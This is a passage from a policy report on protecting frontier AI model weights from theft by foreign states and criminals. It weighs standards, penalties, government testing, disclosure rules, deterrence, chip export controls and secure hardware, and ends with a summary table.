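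The electricity grid has had binding rules for longer. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforces security standards called CIP, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. In 2019 it announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations. But the first version of the standards let companies decide which of their assets were critical, and in a 2009 NERC survey only 29 per cent of power generators said they had any. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria wrote that year, in *Security Economics and Critical National Infrastructure*, that some plants were making the grid less reliable by giving up the ability to restart without outside power, because having that ability brought them under the rules.

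NERC replaced self-selection with fixed criteria in 2016. Its standards still exclude most local distribution, and the security company Dragos reported in 2025 that Chinese state hackers had spent more than 300 days inside a small Massachusetts utility. An AI standard could leave similar gaps if it covered only "unreleased" weights, or only models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

A standard also needs a penalty large enough to deter labs from ignoring it. In the earlier spending example, the lab would have to spend an extra $950 million to reach the level that is best for the public, which would lower its expected losses by $213 million. Ignoring the standard would therefore save it $737 million. If an auditor had a 50 per cent chance of catching the lab, the penalty would have to be about $1.5 billion to cancel that saving, more than twice the largest European fine for a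 lab with $20 billion in revenue. Blocking the lab's sales for 27 days would cost it about as much in revenue, so a power to stop a release could work better than a fine.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests keeping audits from becoming paperwork by having auditors test controls directly, not just read about them, and barring them from selling advice to the companies they audit. It also points to American nuclear power stations, where the regulator keeps at least two inspectors on site full-time. A resident inspector could notice when a lab suspends a control to meet a deadline, which an annual visit would probably miss.

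The government can set security requirements faster through contracts than through a new law. NIST's draft on AI data centres is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts. The government could require SL3 of any lab that wants its business. This requirement would have little effect on a lab that could do without those contracts.

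### Government help

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The quickest way for the government to help is to warn labs about threats. Mehta reports that Brianna Rosen, the former White House official who said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fully meets SL3, wants labs to have access to classified threat assessments. These would let a lab spend its money defending against the attacks a state is actually preparing.

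Victims often need outside help to discover a breach. Mandiant, a company that investigates breaches, found that 57 per cent of the victims it worked with in 2024 first heard about the breach from someone else, sometimes through the attackers' ransom note. Government agencies could start warning labs within months, though they would have to give some lab staff security clearances and would withhold anything that might expose a source.

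The government could also attack the labs itself, with their permission. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command do this every quarter, and that labs be required to fix critical faults quickly. Britain has done something similar with its banks since 2014 through CBEST, a Bank of England scheme in which approved testers imitate real attackers against a bank's live systems. The published summaries repeatedly list basic faults such as weak passwords. The banks already faced regular audits, so realistic tests seem to find problems that audits miss. A test with zero-days would also show whether a lab's inner layers hold after the outer ones fail, which is the most important question at SL5.

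A third form of help is a government computing site that could take in a lab's weights in an emergency. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends a prototype built to SL4 or SL5. It cites RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. Both are far below Nevo's figure of tens of billions, because the prototype would run finished models at a modest scale. If a theft would cost the public $100 billion, the larger site would pay for itself by cutting the chance of one theft by about a third of a percentage point.

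However, storing several labs' weights in one place would create a very attractive target, and governments lose secrets too. Besides the CIA's hacking tools, the United States lost the personal records of about 22 million people, including security clearance files, in a breach of its personnel office discovered in 2015.

CAISI would need more money to organise much of this. It has about $15 million a year, the president's 2027 budget requests $27 million, and a separate report by IFP estimates that it needs $84 million. Most of the $84 million would pay for testing what models can do. IFP says CAISI could not take on protecting AI companies' secrets with $26 million, so the $27 million request would probably do little to protect weights.

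### Who pays for the help, and who controls it?

Subsidies for security would go to some of the world's richest companies, and could replace money the labs would have spent anyway. In the earlier example, a theft costs society $100 billion, of which the lab bears $5 billion, so the lab gets only 5 per cent of the benefit from each extra dollar of security. The government would have to pay 95 per cent of the lab's security bill to persuade it to spend $1.17 billion, the best amount for the public. The lab would then pay about $59 million, instead of the $224 million it would have spent without a subsidy.

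A subsidy that starts only above $224 million would avoid most of this waste. The lab would pay about $271 million in total and the government about $900 million. But the government would have to know what the lab had planned to spend, and the lab would have a reason to understate it. A mandate puts the whole cost on the lab and its shareholders, which seems fairer for SL3 and SL4. Public money is easier to justify for things no lab would build alone, such as a shared site or a better chip that every lab can use.

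The other worry is that a government that protects the weights will end up controlling them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States, and couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

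In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) adds that the administration's later framework for AI models amounts to a licensing system. Officials had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. A government with this much discretion could use a security rule to punish a lab it disliked, and a government that held the weights could use them for domestic surveillance.

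These dangers are real, but if labs must face foreign states without help, a foreign state could take control of the weights, and no domestic court or election could restrain it. Published rules and a right of appeal would help, as would having the government guard the building while the lab keeps the keys that decrypt the weights. Warnings and testing carry less risk of domestic state control than government-owned sites, because the weights stay with the lab.

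### Agreements among labs

Labs could agree on a minimum level of security without waiting for a law. Each would still be tempted to hurry, as in the earlier two-lab example, so an agreement would need outside inspection to work. It would also need almost every lab to join. Suppose five labs have equally good models. If each has a 5 per cent yearly risk of theft, the chance that at least one loses its weights is about 23 per cent. If one of the five stays outside the agreement and has a 30 per cent risk, the chance rises to 43 per cent.

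The payment card industry has run a private security standard since 2004. Card networks can enforce it by fining companies or refusing to process their payments. AI labs have no equivalent enforcer, although the few cloud companies and chipmakers they all depend on might be able to do this. Certification does not guarantee security, however. Target, an American retailer, passed its card security assessment in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen the details of 40 million cards.

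Sharing information about attacks is less of a burden on the labs. Suppose a state uses the same exploit against five labs in turn, and each has a 20 per cent chance of noticing. If the labs tell one another immediately and can block the exploit, the chance that it still works at the fifth lab falls to 41 per cent. *AI Security Priorities* recommends a permanent organisation for this, like those that banks and energy companies have. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, does some of this work, but not all developers belong to it.

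Antitrust law makes labs cautious about any of these agreements. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

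The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is technical and very different from prices. IFP wants both agencies to issue similar guidance for AI companies, and Congress to put the protection into law. The legal position of a common security minimum is less certain, because it raises costs and large labs could set it high enough to keep small rivals out. An agreement to delay models until their security is adequate carries the most legal risk, because it restricts what customers can buy. This favours agency guidance for threat sharing, which could come within months, and a government standard instead of a private agreement for minimum security and delays.

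### Disclosure

Disclosing a theft makes the lab bear more of the loss, because customers, investors and officials can react to the theft. In an earlier example, making every theft public more than tripled the amount the lab would choose to spend on security.

Breach notification laws have a much smaller measured effect. American states began passing them in 2002 but did so at different times, which made it possible to compare states with and without a law. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used reports of identity theft from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. A cut of that size would lower a lab's yearly risk of theft from 5.5 to about 5.2 per cent.

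The comparison is loose and could err in either direction. People told that a company has lost their data can cancel a card or watch their accounts, so some of the 6.1 per cent may come from their precautions. The future victims of a stolen model can't take similar precautions. But a lab has far more to lose from announcing a theft than a shop that leaks some customer records.

The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, which PolicyRisk says include stolen weights. The final wording matters, because California's law also mentions stolen weights but exempts a theft that has hurt nobody. A reporting duty can also discourage labs from looking for thefts, since they can't report one they haven't noticed. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring labs to log every large transfer from systems that hold weights and by punishing late reports more heavily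 than prompt ones.

A public security rating, such as a certificate that a lab has reached SL3, would give buyers and investors information about the lab's security that they now lack. The evidence that public ratings work is weaker than it once looked. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants cut hospital admissions for food poisoning, but the effect disappeared when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the data. Diners also have a personal stake in hygiene, whereas most of a lab's customers lose little when someone copies its model. A security rating would probably influence insurers, investors and government buyers most, though it could also show attackers which lab to try first.

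Whistleblowers can reveal, before a theft occurs, that a lab is not keeping its promises. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities. Rewards may matter as much as protection. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees had exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of the money the government recovers. The whistleblower who exposed MORSECORP's false score received such a share, $851,000. A lab employee who went to the press could also reveal a weakness to attackers, so the law would need a confidential channel to officials able to judge the report.

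### Punishing the thief

A government can make an attack less profitable by punishing the state behind it. Suppose a state values a lab's weights at $500 million and would spend $10 million on an operation with a one-in-ten chance of stealing them. Its expected profit is $40 million. If one operation in five leads to a public accusation and a response, each response has to cost the state at least $200 million to remove that profit.

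Indictments rarely do attackers much harm. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. It did catch Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation, after he travelled to Belgium in 2018. A judge sentenced Xu to 20 years, but he went home in a prisoner exchange after six years in custody. Sanctions can do more harm, particularly to a company that uses stolen technology and wants to sell its products abroad. They would work less well against a spy agency that runs a stolen model in private.

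In September 2015, after reports that Washington was preparing sanctions, China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help their own companies. The security company FireEye found in June 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline began in 2014, before the agreement, and FireEye thought a reorganisation of China's military and a campaign against corruption had contributed. The remaining groups may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018, American officials were saying China had broken its promise.

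Pressure may have reduced commercial hacking for a few years, which would be valuable if a model's lead over its rivals lasts only months. But weights are harder to protect this way than ordinary trade secrets, because the agreement never covered spying for national security, and a state could easily claim that purpose for an advanced AI model.

*AI Security Priorities* lists a national deterrence strategy among its ten most important measures. The strategy would combine a detailed secret policy for responding to different attacks with a shorter, vaguer public warning. Much of this would need only a government decision, so it could happen quickly. But a public warning would show rivals how valuable the weights are, and a harsh response could lead to retaliation. The United States may also hesitate to outlaw a kind of spying it would like to do itself.

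### Making the stolen file less useful

Export controls on chips lower the thief's gain from copying a model, because the thief needs chips to run it. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and could have well over 100 times as much with tighter controls. It says Chinese companies close part of the gap by buying chips that Washington has approved for sale, smuggling others and renting more in foreign data centres. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced NVIDIA chips through a cloud service in Thailand. Congress is considering a bill intended to make smuggling harder by requiring chips to report their location.

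In the earlier example, each chip running a stolen model earned the thief $1,000 a month more than a chip running an open-weight model. The table assumes a one-in-ten chance of success, and the last column subtracts the operation's $10 million cost.

| Thief's chips | Months the model stays ahead | Value of the weights | Expected profit from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 8 | $400 million | $30 million |
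| 5,000 | 8 | $40 million | A loss of $6 million |
| 5,000 | 24 | $120 million | $2 million |

Cutting the thief's chips from 50,000 to 5,000 makes the theft unprofitable. But tighter chip controls would also slow the development of rival models. IFP thinks tighter controls and better defences against distillation could together extend America's lead from about eight months to more than two years. A stolen model would then stay useful for longer, and in the last row the theft is profitable again. A developer short of chips also has more reason to steal a model it can't train. Controls work best against a thief who needs to run the model on a large scale, and do little against an intelligence service that needs it for only a few very valuable tasks.

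A more direct approach is to make the weights run only on approved hardware. *AI Security Priorities* describes a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store the weights, run the model inside and accept only a few fixed commands. The weights would stay encrypted outside the device, so a thief who copied the file could not run the model. The module would also have far less to attack than ordinary confidential computing, which depends on dozens of components, any of which could expose the weights.

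Nobody has built such a module for a frontier model. Firms estimate that resistance to tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete device would take longer. The module would also make security depend on the decryption key, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper. The film industry similarly encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could show them, but programmers broke the system in 1999, helped by a software player whose key was poorly protected. A lab would have fewer devices to protect than the film industry had, but it would still need to protect the weights during training, before they reached the module.

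### Buying and fixing flaws

Governments could also raise attackers' costs by removing the flaws they use. In 2014, Dan Geer, then head of security at the CIA's venture capital fund, proposed that the United States outbid everyone else for zero-days, if necessary at ten times the price, and then publish them. The four exploits priced earlier at $2.2 million would cost $22 million at ten times the price, a small sum for a government.

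The proposal works only if attackers hold the same flaws that the government buys. In the RAND study of a secret stockpile, outsiders found 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a typical year. If an attacker's stockpile overlapped with the government's purchases to the same extent, buying 100 flaws at $1 million each would deprive the attacker of about six, at more than $17 million apiece. High public prices would also attract more people to search for flaws, and some of them would sell to attackers.

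AI makes it cheaper to search for flaws than to buy them. IFP supports Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort that would use AI to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source code and give free computing power to those who defend critical infrastructure. It could begin within months and would protect far more than AI labs. Buying flaws might still make sense for the firewalls and other specialised products that labs use, which AI models have searched less. A top state could still fall back on flaws nobody else had found, a recruited employee or a break-in.

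### Which proposals matter at which level?

Labs could reach SL3 mostly with measures they already know how to take, so a change in incentives could work quickly. A standard with real tests and a large penalty looks like the strongest incentive, supported by whistleblowers and shared warnings. The same incentives could bring labs to SL4 if the standard requires it and the labs have time to rebuild. Incident reporting and ratings would help a little.

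Larger penalties can't bring a lab to SL5 while the equipment this requires doesn't exist. Government testing, shared sites and new hardware matter more at that level, and work on them has to start years before they are needed. Chip controls and deterrence don't raise a lab's security level, but they can discourage a state that could get through its defences. None of these measures replaces basic security, because a state doesn't need the kind of operation SL5 is meant to stop if even criminals could steal the lab's weights.

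| Proposal | Main effect | Attackers most affected | Time to take effect | Evidence from other fields | Main danger | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards with outside audits | Makes theft harder | OC3, OC4 | One to three years, perhaps longer | Mixed (CMMC, electricity grid) | Paperwork and narrow definitions | SL3, SL4 |
| Warnings and government testing | Makes theft harder | OC4, OC5 | Months | Bank tests find real faults | The state learns the lab's secrets | SL3 to SL5 |
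| Shared secure sites and funding | Makes theft harder | OC4, OC5 | Several years | Weak; governments suffer breaches too | State control, waste, one richer target | SL5 |
| Common minimum security | Makes theft harder | OC3, OC4 | About a year | Mixed (payment cards) | Lawsuits, labs that stay outside | SL3, SL4 |
| Shared threat information | Makes exploits less reusable | OC3, OC4 | Months | Common practice, little measurement | Leaks of sensitive details | SL3, SL4 |
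| Incident reporting | Lab bears more of the loss | OC3, OC4 | One to two years | 6.1% less identity theft from breaches | Labs stop looking for thefts | SL3, SL4 |
| Security ratings | Lab bears more of the loss | OC3, OC4 | One to two years | Disputed (restaurant grades) | Attackers see the weakest lab | SL3, SL4 |
| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Exposes weak security | OC3, OC4 | About a year | Good (health care fraud) | Disclosure of weaknesses | SL3, SL4 |
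| Sanctions, indictments and agreements | Makes attacks costlier | OC4, perhaps OC5 | Months | Hacking fell for a few years, cause unclear | Retaliation | Alongside any level |
| Chip export controls | Lowers the gain | Thieves who need many chips | Already in force | A large computing gap, with leaks | A longer lead makes weights worth more | Alongside any level |
| Weights locked to approved hardware | Lowers the gain | OC4, OC5 | Several years | Mixed (signing keys, DVDs) | Theft of the key | SL5 |
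| Public search for and purchase of flaws | Makes attacks costlier | OC3, OC4 | Months | Low overlap in the one stockpile studied | Higher prices attract more sellers | SL3, SL4 |
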